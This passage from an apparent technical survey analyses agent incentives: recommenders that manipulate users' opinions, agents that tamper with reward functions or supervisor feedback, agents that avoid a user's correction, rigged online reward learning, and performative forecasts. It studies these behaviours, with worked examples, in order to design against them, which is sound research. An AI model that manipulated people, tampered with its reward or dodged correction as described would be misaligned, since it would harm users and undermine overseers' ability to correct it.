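This theorem doesn't directly cover manipulation, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect anything else that affects its utility, whereas a manipulative recommender changes opinions to get clicks. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this assumption, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. In the workshop version, however, the method for recovering the graph must be given the probabilities of whatever the decision directly affects. For the recommender, this includes the effect of posts on opinions, which is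 half of what a manipulator would need to know. The workshop version also requires an optimal agent. In a shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan wrote that they were still extending their results to agents with some regret.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take a different route to agents that act on their surroundings. Their agent pursues goals made up of as many as n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − f times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate of the probability p that a given action leads from one state to another. The error in this estimate is at most

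√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

An agent that handles longer goals therefore needs a more accurate model, even if it often fails. But the bound is loose for rare events. The persuasive post had a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning someone into a user who clicks on everything. For an agent with n = 100 and f = 0.1, the error in that probability could be 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. To bring this bound below 0.0005, the agent would have to manage goals with about 8,900 sub-goals. As Richens and colleagues say, an imperfect agent may not need to learn some unlikely transitions.

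### Could the agent overlook a weak link?

So the hope has some basis. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a formula that makes it more precise. Suppose that an agent chooses between two actions, and measure its regret as a fraction of the best attainable value. Then

probability of the worse action = regret ÷ relative gap

where the relative gap is the difference in value between the actions, divided by the value of the better one. At a leak of 0.07, post B earns 0.5024 and post A earns 0.50, so the relative gap is about 0.48%. A recommender with a regret of 0.5% could show post A every time. One with a regret of 0.1% would have to show post B to at least 79% of users. If actual clicks made up the whole reward, the relative gap would be 37.5%, and even the recommender with 0.5% regret would have to show post B almost 99% of the time.

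A good agent may therefore miss a leak just above the threshold, while a slightly better one will mostly exploit it. The agent's ignorance is a poor safeguard because developers are always trying to reduce regret. A design can also pass its safety tests with one version of an agent and fail with the next, even though the leak hasn't changed.

These theorems also establish only the minimum an agent must have learned to perform as well as it does, and it may know much more. Nayebi notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. But an agent can learn about persuasion from other tasks. A language model used as a recommender will have been trained on a great deal of text about how to change people's minds before it shows anyone a post.

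*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) observes that the earlier theorems all give the agent an explicit label for its task or environment. This is a point in the optimists' favour, because nobody tells a recommender that its click-prediction model has begun to leak, and it must infer this from its rewards. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known change is strictly easier than adapting to an unknown one, so whatever an agent must know in the easier case it must also know in the harder one. That is right for an agent that copes with unknown changes, but a recommender that copes only with familiar conditions might miss the leak for some time.

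How much reward an agent can gain through a causal link matters more than how weak the link looks. With a long horizon, an agent that ignored the one-in-a-thousand link would have enormous regret. Even if the general theorems allow the agent not to know some things, it can't do well at that task without showing persuasive posts.

### How many users it takes to rule out a link

If designers can't count on the agent to miss a weak link, they need to find out for themselves whether the link is there. The obvious experiment is to show persuasive posts to one group of users and neutral posts to another, and then see whether the first group clicks more on the same later posts. For a test at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance (or power) of detecting a real difference of size s, each group needs about

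N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / s²

users, where p is the click rate. At a click rate of 50%, this comes to 3.92/s².

| Difference in click rate | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |
| 0.01 points | 390 million |

Because s is squared, detecting a difference one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many users. Only the largest platforms could run the experiments in the last two rows.

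The margin determines which row the designers need, because the experiment has to rule out an increase in the agent's reward as large as the margin. The recommender's margin is 0.02, which requires about 9,800 users per group if the reward for each user is either 0 or 1. Predicted clicks usually vary less than that, so fewer users might be enough. A margin of 0.001 would require 3.9 million per group, and if the margin is zero, no experiment is large enough. Doubling the margin cuts the number of users needed to a quarter, so it may be easier to make the agent give up some reward to manipulate than to prove that it has nothing to gain.

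A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a link. With 39,000 users per group, a test still has a 20% chance of missing a real one-point difference. The designers should check that the whole confidence interval for the effect lies below the margin.

Designers can test every causal route from persuasion to reward at once, instead of testing each arrow separately, with an experiment that compares the agent's total reward from a persuasive policy and an honest one. The comparison includes routes that nobody thought to draw, and it avoids the nested counterfactual. But it tests only the persuasive policies that the designers have thought of.

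The agent may search more widely than its designers, and with more data. A recommender that learns from 100 million users has a hundred times as much data as an experiment on a million, and could in principle pick up effects a tenth as large. It can also tailor its posts to each user. Suppose that persuasion raises the click rate from 50% to 80%, but only for one user in a hundred. The average click rate then rises by 0.3 percentage points, and an experiment on all users would need about 436,000 people per group to detect the change. An experiment on the susceptible users alone would need only about 40 per group. A recommender that learns to recognise these users can find the link long before the designers' experiment does.

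## Objectives that ignore effects through a protected part of the world

Designers who can't rule out a link between persuasion and reward can try to make the link irrelevant by rewarding the agent as if it had never changed anyone's opinions. Rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks was one attempt at this. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method and shows that several earlier designs are versions of it.

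The method is for delicate states, such as opinions, share prices and the software that computes an agent's reward. A share price counts because the law may forbid a trading system to move it deliberately. The reward software counts because an agent that rewrites it may also remove any penalty for doing so.

### A person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues explain the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1, because most of the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward itself but clears the path. An ordinary agent does this and takes the short path for a reward of 10.

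In a case this simple, designers could just add a penalty for barging. The method is for cases where nobody can write the penalty down. It has four steps:

1. Mark the delicate state. Here it is the person's position, which is either "path" or "river". The agent may use everything else (the robust state) freely.
2. Choose a default action, and a policy for the agent's later moves. The default here could be to stand still.
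3. Work out what the delicate state would have been under the default. If the agent stands still, the person stays on the path.
4. Reward the agent for what its real action would have earned with the delicate state held at those values.

If Z(ā) is the delicate state under the default action ā, the agent picks the action a that maximises

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

The full definition also subtracts the utility of the default action, but that utility is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect the choice. The expression is a nested counterfactual, like the one in the definition of an instrumental control incentive, but here it is the agent's objective rather than a test for an incentive.

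Because the agent's utility is calculated as if the person stayed on the path, the agent gains nothing by going the short way, whatever it does to the real person. It therefore has no reason to barge and takes the long path. In the diagram, the method cuts every arrow from the agent's action or the robust state to the delicate state. This leaves no path in the diagram from the action through the delicate state to the utility, so the graphical criterion rules out the incentive.

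The agent can still respond to accidents. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the designers start the next decision from "river", and the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also considered an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way on purpose, which raised its average return from 1 to 1.43. On a scale that subtracts 11 for barging, it averaged 0.9 and the ordinary agent scored −1.

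### Inaccurate values and leaking values

Step 3 requires facts about a world that never happens, so designers have to estimate them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways. The best is to simulate how the delicate state would develop under a trustworthy policy. If designers can't do that, they can use a rule for how the state tends to change by itself, or hold it at its present value.

Any of these estimates may be wrong. The designers might think the person has already moved, and hold the delicate state at "river" when the person is still on the path. The agent then tries the short way, fails, and may keep trying until the ice cream has melted. This is bad for the designers, but the agent has no incentive to barge, because its objective already treats the way as clear. If moves carry no penalty, barging first scores the same as going straight ahead, but any small penalty per move makes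 going straight ahead better. However large the error, the incentive stays at zero, because the agent's actions cannot change the imputed value.

The situation is different if the imputed value depends on what the agent does. The paper's example has no such leak, but one is easy to add. Suppose that after the agent barges, the imputed state is "river" with probability p, the size of the error, and otherwise "path", as it should be. Whether the agent barges depends on what happens if it then tries the short way and finds it blocked.

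| After a failed attempt | Value of barging first | Barging is optimal if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can take the long path for the full reward | 1 + 9p | p > 0 |
| The agent can take the long path for 0.9 | 0.9 + 9.1p | p > 0.011 |
| The agent has committed itself and gets nothing | 10p | p > 0.1 |

In the first row the margin is zero. An agent that barges, fails and then walks the long way round still earns 1, the same as if it had left the person alone, so any chance of getting 10 makes barging worthwhile. If each new attempt draws the imputed state afresh, the agent can keep trying until it gets through, and barging is worth the full 10 however small p is. With a discount factor of 0.99, wasted moves slightly reduce the return, which raises the threshold in the first row to about 0.002 if the agent tries only once.

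In the last row the margin is 1 and the gain is 10, so the agent tolerates a leak of up to 10%. But if the agent can see the imputed state before it chooses, it will try the short way only when that way is clear, and the threshold drops back to zero.

A simple programming mistake can create such a leak. When designers hold the delicate state at its present value, they have to keep that value for the agent's whole plan. If the software updates it after each move within the plan, barging puts "river" into the next move and p is 1. The agent then has the ordinary objective again. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers get this objective if they impute the values that the real environment produces.

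### Frozen models of users

The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks uses the third kind of estimate, which predicts clicks as if the user's opinions had kept their original values. The data can introduce a leak into this estimate.

In the earlier example, the persuasive post B outscores the honest post A once changed opinions account for more than 6.25% of B's score. Suppose the designers train the click-prediction model on old logs, in which similar posts had already persuaded 10% of the people who saw B. The model then ranks B above A. It is frozen in the ordinary sense, because nobody has changed it since training. But it in effect imputes changed opinions to some readers of B and to no readers of A, so the imputed state depends on the choice of post.

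*Discovering Agents* (2022) makes a related criticism of the original diagram for this design. The diagram fits both a model that predicts what the original user would click and a model trained in the usual way on past clicks, but only the first removes the incentive. To tell them apart, the paper adds a second node for each variable, which stands for the rule that determines its value. An arrow between two of these new nodes means that changing one rule would change the other. Designers can then ask what would happen if users' opinions responded differently to posts. If the predictions would change, and the recommender would learn to show different posts, it is adapting to its own influence on people.

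The paper concludes that designers can trust the graphical criterion only when no arrows lead into the rules for the variables outside the agent's control, which it describes as a fairly reasonable assumption in general. The assumption is much less reasonable for a click-prediction model that learns from people's behaviour, because that learning creates such an arrow.

### Frozen reward functions

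The delicate state can also be the agent's own reward function. In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent judges every future it considers by the reward function it has now, so it would see no gain in replacing that function with a more generous one. The idea goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) tests the idea on a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function favours rocks by mistake. The user corrects the reward function if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip the reward for rocks or for diamonds by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects them all.

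Freezing the reward function makes the tiles unattractive, but the agent may still have a reason to avoid the user. If it foresees that it will act on the corrected function after meeting the user, it stays away and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though it would always follow the present function, it has no reason to stay away, so it passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. In the first case, the correction still affects the objective through the agent's own later actions, which is why step 2 of the general method also fixes a policy for later moves.

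Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suspect that common learning algorithms differ in this respect, though nobody designed them to. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may account for the change in advance, while Q-learning may ignore it.

Their proofs also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. They accept that this will often not hold exactly, and recommend judging each case separately. The assumption could fail if, say, other agents can read the function and will cooperate only with an agent whose function looks cooperative. The agent then has a reason to rewrite it. The margin matters here too, and it may be small, since the agent needs only a short detour to step on a tile. Path-specific objectives don't need the assumption, because they hold the delicate state at its default values both when simulating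 the rest of the world and when computing the reward. In that simulation, a rewritten function would have no effect on the other agents.

Farquhar and colleagues fit other designs into the same scheme, including counterfactual reward learning, which uses the reward function the agent would have learned under a safe policy. An agent can also prepare for a shutdown instruction while disregarding any influence it has over whether the instruction comes, and *Human Control* (2023) shows that this too is a special case of a path-specific objective.

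### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) protects the feedback that a supervisor gives during training. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. In the general method's terms, the default action is a second draw from the agent's own policy.

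Suppose that carrying out a tampering action adds some amount c to whatever rating comes back. The agent's expected update is then

E[rating × ∇ log π(query)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(query)]

where π(query) is the probability of asking about that action, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the policy to make it more likely. The second term separates into a product because c depends on the action taken and not on the query. Its last factor is always zero, since probabilities have to add up to 1 and can't all rise together. Tampering therefore inflates the ratings of honest and dishonest actions alike, and training doesn't favour either.

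The experiments used a simulated 3D world in which the agent collects apples. The software stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. These are the results for one of the tasks, using the policy-gradient version of each approval method.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
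| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent with nothing to gain from the blocks still disturbs them in 6% of episodes (last row), so this rate serves as a floor. Decoupled approval reaches it, but most of the improvement over ordinary reward comes simply from using approval, which the agent maximises one step at a time. Each figure averages only two training runs.

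The proof assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only the ratings of queries about themselves. An assistant might, for example, flatter its user in a way that makes the user approve of flattery. Suppose the supervisor rates honest actions 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to the rating of a query about tampering but nothing to other ratings. If the agent tampers a fraction τ of the time, a query about tampering earns 10τ on average, compared with 1 for a query about an honest action. Training therefore discourages tampering if τ is below 0.1 and encourages it if τ is above 0.1. This is consistent with Uesato and colleagues' suspicion that their method can still work when such actions are possible, if the agent rarely chooses them.

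They also found a dependence that is much harder to spot. In a toy problem with two actions, a Q-learning version of the method learned to tamper even though tampering inflated the ratings for all queries equally and the agent drew its action and its query independently at every step. This happened because both draws came from the same policy, which changed during training. When the policy made tampering more likely, it also made queries about tampering more likely, so those queries tended to coincide with inflated ratings. The remedy is to weight each update in inverse proportion to the probability of its query. With this correction, the desired action was ahead more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 without it. Within any one step, the choice of query had no causal influence on whether the rating was inflated, so a designer looking for a causal path between them wouldn't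 have found one.

### What experiments can't measure

Designers can estimate a path-specific objective by experiment when the effect takes only one step, but not when it takes more, no matter how much data they have.

Suppose a post makes someone stay on the site longer. The longer visit brings more clicks, which the designers are happy to reward. It also exposes the person to more posts, which later change their opinions. To compute the objective, the designers need the number of clicks from a user who stayed longer but whose opinions developed as if they hadn't, and no such user exists. Farquhar and colleagues cite Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, who proved that this problem arises whenever a variable affected by the action affects the utility both along a path that counts and along one that doesn't. In Farquhar and colleagues' general diagram, the robust state after the first step is such a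 variable.

They answer that the objective can still be computed in a simulator, where designers can run the same user twice with the same random numbers. Milder assumptions might at least bound it in some other cases. They add that their three estimates remove the incentive even when inaccurate, because none of them includes a path from the agent's action to the delicate state.

This is a good answer, and it makes the method more practical than the theorem suggests. Designers can't check whether the imputed value is accurate here, but they can at least partly check whether it is independent of the agent's action, by looking at whether the code that produces it takes the action as an input. In the click logs and the toy problem, someone reading the code for a single decision would have missed the dependence, because it came in through the history of training.

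### Results in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a simulation of content recommendation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, it draws some users, with more loyal types drawn more often, and a small neural network picks an article for each. The user's chance of clicking depends on their interest in that type of article. A click makes that type of user more loyal. Users also become slightly more interested in the type of article they saw, whether or not they clicked.

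Twenty of these networks learn side by side, each improving its predictions by gradient descent. Every ten steps, the best performers replace the worst. This selection creates the incentive, because a network that has made its users more predictable scores better and gets copied.

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service. They then changed the selection score to use imputed values for interests. One version used the users' original interests, another used the interests they would have developed under random recommendations, and a third used a simple rule that slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step.

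Over 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests, and the version based on random recommendations reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy and the changes in loyalty stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Encouragingly, the two cruder estimates worked almost as well as the more principled one, as we'd expect if independence matters more than accuracy.

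Interests kept drifting all the same. Even a recommender that picked articles completely at random caused some drift, because the simulation makes people like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more, since it shows people the same topics again and again. The experiment therefore can't tell us how much real users' interests would drift without the incentive. (Context swapping, the remedy that Krueger and colleagues had proposed, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.)

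### Influence without an incentive

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a more general objection in 2021. If the delicate state carries information about the utility, an agent may still influence that state systematically even though it has no incentive to.

Suppose that people won over by persuasive posts also pick up a movement's slogans. The designers hold opinions at their original values but let vocabulary change, since it seems harmless. New opinions and new slogans always appear together in the data, so a model can fit the extra clicks equally well using either. If it uses the slogans, holding opinions fixed doesn't change its predictions, and persuasive posts keep their high scores. The agent then still behaves as if it were trying to change opinions, even though the designers imputed the right opinions independently of its action. They could mark vocabulary as delicate too,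 but there may be many such variables, and each one they protect leaves the recommender with less information to use.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and relate it to a condition they call stability. A delicate state is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, and they point out that the earlier designs have the same requirement, which had gone unacknowledged.

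A small change to the example of posts A and B would make stability fail. If B got 0.51 clicks instead of 0.48 from users with their original opinions, even a recommender with no leak would show B to everyone, and it would change their opinions as much as a recommender with an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example, in which the content that people already find most interesting would also radicalise them.

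They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hold on to them under pressure from many directions, and that the software computing a reward may be stable if it is well isolated. But they admit that stability is hard to prove and call it "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) avoids relying on stability by also counting accidental side effects as incentives for influence. This broader definition is more natural for someone whose opinions have changed. The narrower one is still useful to designers because the two kinds of influence need different remedies, and cutting a path only addresses influence that the agent benefits from.

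Krueger and colleagues argue against going further and rewarding the agent for keeping people's opinions as they are, since people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument. In a later summary of this research, Ward, Everitt and colleagues agree that path-specific objectives have the advantage of not making an agent resist such changes. However, these objectives don't help against echo chambers, where an agent that is indifferent to people's opinions keeps showing them more of what they already like. An impact penalty might help, but it would again give the agent a reason to control people's opinions, this time to stop them from developing new interests.

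## Agents that learn their reward function while acting

A recommender that holds its users' opinions at their original values can't take account of anything they have learned since. Designers may therefore want an agent that keeps learning what people want while it works for them. Such an agent can influence the evidence it learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proposes two conditions meant to stop the agent from exploiting that influence.

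The agent's learning process can be described as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function that might be the right one, given everything the agent has done and observed.

### Which parent to ask

The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The first answer settles the question. Reward is easier to get in banking, so the child earns 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". The child knows this beforehand and wants as much reward as possible under whichever reward function it ends up with.

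A learning process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to discovering facts that the agent can't change. There must be a fixed rule that links each possible world to reward functions, such that

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) · P(world | history)

where the sum runs over all the worlds the agent thinks possible. The agent's actions can change how much it knows, but not which reward function is right.

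Unriggability is a weaker condition. It concerns the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The learning process is unriggable if, at every point, the agent expects this average to come out the same whatever it does next.

Whether the child's learning process meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Learning process |
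|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

With independent parents, the mother might favour banking and the father medicine. No fact about that world determines the right career, because the child settles it by choosing whom to ask. The process is still unriggable, because the opposite disagreement is just as likely. In general, asking the mother is worth more than asking the father by

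9 × [P(mother banker, father doctor) − P(mother doctor, father banker)]

which is zero when the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely.

### Reversing the goal without rigging

An agent can also exploit an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides its side, and it earns 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it will play White when its goal is for White not to win, and Black when its goal is for White to win.

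The agent has a one-half chance of ending up with the goal "White wins" whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But it still makes the swap and then loses on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested that uninfluenceability is like requiring that the agent's decision has no effect on the reward function in any individual case, while unriggability requires only that the effects average out to zero. In the chess example, the swap reverses the goal in every game but leaves the average unchanged.

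### The sacrifice theorem

A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 for a banker is more than 1 for a doctor. Yet under either reward function, the child would have been better off avoiding that loss. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the agent could learn.

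"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" calls a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects, on average, to learn. The paper proves that a process is riggable if and only if, under some relabelling of its reward functions, the optimal agent sacrifices reward with certainty. This means the agent chooses a policy that is sure to earn less than some other policy on every reward function it might learn. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages. An optimal agent with an unriggable process therefore never makes such a sacrifice.

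The theorem doesn't distinguish small sacrifices from large ones, so it doesn't show whether a slightly riggable process is slightly bad or very bad. The proof depends only on whether two policies lead to different average reward functions, not on how large the difference is.

The parent example lets us calculate the size of the incentive. Suppose the parents always agree, except with probability ε, when the mother says banker and the father says doctor. The remaining probability is split equally between both saying banker and both saying doctor. Asking the mother is then worth 5.5 + 4.5ε and asking the father 5.5 − 4.5ε. The difference is 9ε, so the gain G is 9, and the margin Δ is how much more reward the agent gives up to ask the mother than to ask the father.

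| Extra cost of asking the mother | Error above which the child asks her |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.111 |

Without a penalty for moving, any error determines the agent's choice. The middle row corresponds to a small grid in which Armstrong and colleagues tested their agents. The mother stands one square further away than the father, and each move carries a penalty of 0.1.

The child will never give up more than 9ε to ask the mother, and a similar limit applies to other learning processes. Suppose that no choice of policy can shift the probabilities of the reward functions by more than ε in total variation distance. If the agent prefers policy A to a policy B that is better by at least s under every reward function, then

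s ≤ ε × spread

where the spread is the difference between the most A can earn under the most generous reward function and the most it can earn under the least generous one. The agent loses at least s by choosing A and can only make up for it by landing on a more generous reward function slightly more often.

The theorem is compatible with this limit because it allows relabelled rewards of any size. At ε = 0.01, the reward functions must differ by at least 100 before the agent will sacrifice 1 unit of reward. In this example, the proof's construction sets them at about 100 for banking and −100 for medicine. So a slightly riggable process leads to large sacrifices only if the agent's reward depends very heavily on which reward function it learns.

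As with the recommender, the limit doesn't cover harm to other people, and the safe range shrinks if the rewards repeat. If the child loses 1 only once but receives its 10 or 1 every year for 40 years, the threshold falls from 1/9 to 1/360. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves a general result of this kind for a simple model in which an AI system can permanently change a person's preferences. If the change raises the average reward per step by any fixed amount, making it is optimal over a long enough horizon, however much reward is lost at first.

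### What the parent would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent learn what it would have learned under a fixed default policy. They illustrate this with a reward function in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write that function itself. If it is told to maximise the function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own doesn't help, because what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

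For each possible world, the designers work out which histories the default policy would produce and which reward functions the original process would have learned from them. The resulting probabilities depend on the world and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does.

The grid experiments compared this counterfactual agent with a standard one. The agent can collect money one step north of its starting square, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope one step south, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. An agent that asks neither parent continues to give the two careers equal weight. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct by definition. Armstrong and colleagues trained the agents by Q-learning, 1,000 times for each set-up. The table gives the values of the policies the agents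 converged on.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, equally likely | Asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
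| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When only the mother favours banking, the standard agent walks to her and back to hear an answer it already knows, because its learning process does not settle on banking until it has asked. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The figure of 2.45 reflects the times when the father's answer differs from the mother's. The paper defines her answer as correct, so the figure is not evidence that she gives better advice.

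The most worrying result is when both parents favour medicine, and the standard agent can predict their answer and avoids hearing it. A much smaller error can have the same effect. Suppose the parents always agree, but they favour banking with probability 0.5 − ε, while an agent that hasn't asked still treats the two careers as equally likely. Asking the father is worth 5.2 − 9ε and asking nobody is worth 4.9, so the agent stops asking once ε exceeds 0.3/9, or about 0.033. As ε crosses that threshold, the agent goes from always doing what its parents want to always taking the money, which is the wrong choice in about 53% of cases, while the reward it calculates for itself stays at 4.9.

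### What the repair has to know

To use the counterfactual repair, designers need to predict how people would have responded to a policy that the agent isn't following. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, write that an agent can learn to estimate this if the causal mechanisms behind people's feedback are learnable, stable, and the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. These conditions are plausible for a parent who answers one question. They are less plausible for someone who has used a recommender for months, because the mechanism that turns experience into feedback may have changed. As with other path-specific objectives, though, a wrong prediction gives the agent a reason to manipulate people only if the prediction depends on what the agent does.

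The main alternative is for the agent to treat the person's true reward function as a hidden fact and infer it from the person's behaviour. The agent can't alter that fact, but the designers have to specify how behaviour reflects it. As Everitt and colleagues explain, the agent can't learn this relationship from data, because it never observes the true rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, with a finite set of demonstrations, a slightly wrong model of human behaviour can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. It also shows that, under mild assumptions about how people behave, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. With the counterfactual repair, the designers don't have to specify this relationship at all.

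Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. Suppose an operator sees the agent do something harmful and changes its reward function. Under a harmless default policy there would have been nothing to correct, so the agent has no reason to adopt the change. As a safeguard, they suggest letting users replace the learning process itself and having the agent plan as if no such replacement will happen, much as in current-reward-function optimisation.

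An assistant that perfectly predicts what a person would have wanted without it can still influence that person in unwanted ways. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. If left alone, he would keep the ambition but not act on it. An assistant that serves the preferences he would have had without it will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

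An uninfluenceable learning process can still be bad. *Reward function learning the learning process* gives the example of an agent that finds out what an adult wants and then does the opposite.

### What "almost unriggable" could mean

Armstrong and colleagues expect any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable. They leave open whether there are compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify. *Reward function learning the learning process* had already suggested that a little rigging might be acceptable in exchange for other advantages, and called for research on how to quantify rigging. No later paper appears to have defined "almost unriggable".

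The size of a design change is a poor guide to whether it gives an agent an incentive to manipulate. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for admitting users to a private part of a forum if they know the password. Letting the bot ask users for the password is harmless in itself. But if its messages can include the password, the bot can reveal it while nominally asking for it, so that every user qualifies.

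A more natural measure is the largest shift in probability that the agent can bring about, which is the ε in the limit on sacrifices. This measure works for an agent that learns nothing else before it acts, but it can fail if the agent gets extra information. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives an example in which the agent finds the mother's diary. If the parents answer independently, the agent can use the diary to decide whether to ask her or the father, and the chance of "banker" rises from 50% to 75%. The process was unriggable only because two kinds of disagreement between the parents were equally likely, and the diary rules one of them out.

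The same thing happens with parents who disagree only 1% of the time. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, a child who knows only that rate asks the father, since rigging is worth just 0.09. If the child learns from diaries that the parents disagree, asking the mother is worth 9, so the child asks her despite the penalty. To prevent rigging in that case too, the margin would have to be 9 instead of 0.09.

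One could instead measure how often two ways of asking would produce different answers. This comes to 1% for the parents who nearly always agree, 50% for the independent parents and 100% for the chess player's swap. Information can reveal a disagreement but can't make disagreements more common, so on average the child gains at most 9 times this probability by rigging, however many diaries it reads. (The measure doesn't cover an agent that avoids asking altogether.)

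An agent's effect on each person's answer is harder to measure than an average shift. Designers can ask two different people the same question, but nobody can observe both of the answers that one person would give depending on how the agent had treated them. A randomised experiment would reveal only the average difference, which can be zero even if the agent's treatment changes every individual answer.

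## Forecasts that influence what they predict

People act on forecasts, and their actions can change the outcomes used to score the forecaster. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) worked out how far this can distort a forecaster's reports. This is one of the few settings in which researchers have calculated a limit on the strength of an incentive, rather than only showing that it exists.

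A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability it gave and what then happened. The rule is proper if the forecaster can expect no better score than it gets by reporting what it believes, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. One example is the quadratic or Brier score. A forecaster that gives an event probability p scores −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

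−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second depends only on how uncertain the event is, and penalises the forecaster most when q is one half. If the forecaster can't change q, its best report is p = q.

If publishing the forecast changes q, the forecaster can also gain by making the event more certain. Researchers call this kind of influence performative prediction, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a prediction changing the part of reality it was about. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people react to it. Oesterheld and colleagues use self-consistency as their standard of honesty.

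### A forecast of 70%

Suppose the self-consistent forecast of some event is p* = 0.7, and that each point added to the published forecast adds α points to the true probability:

q = p* + α(p − p*)

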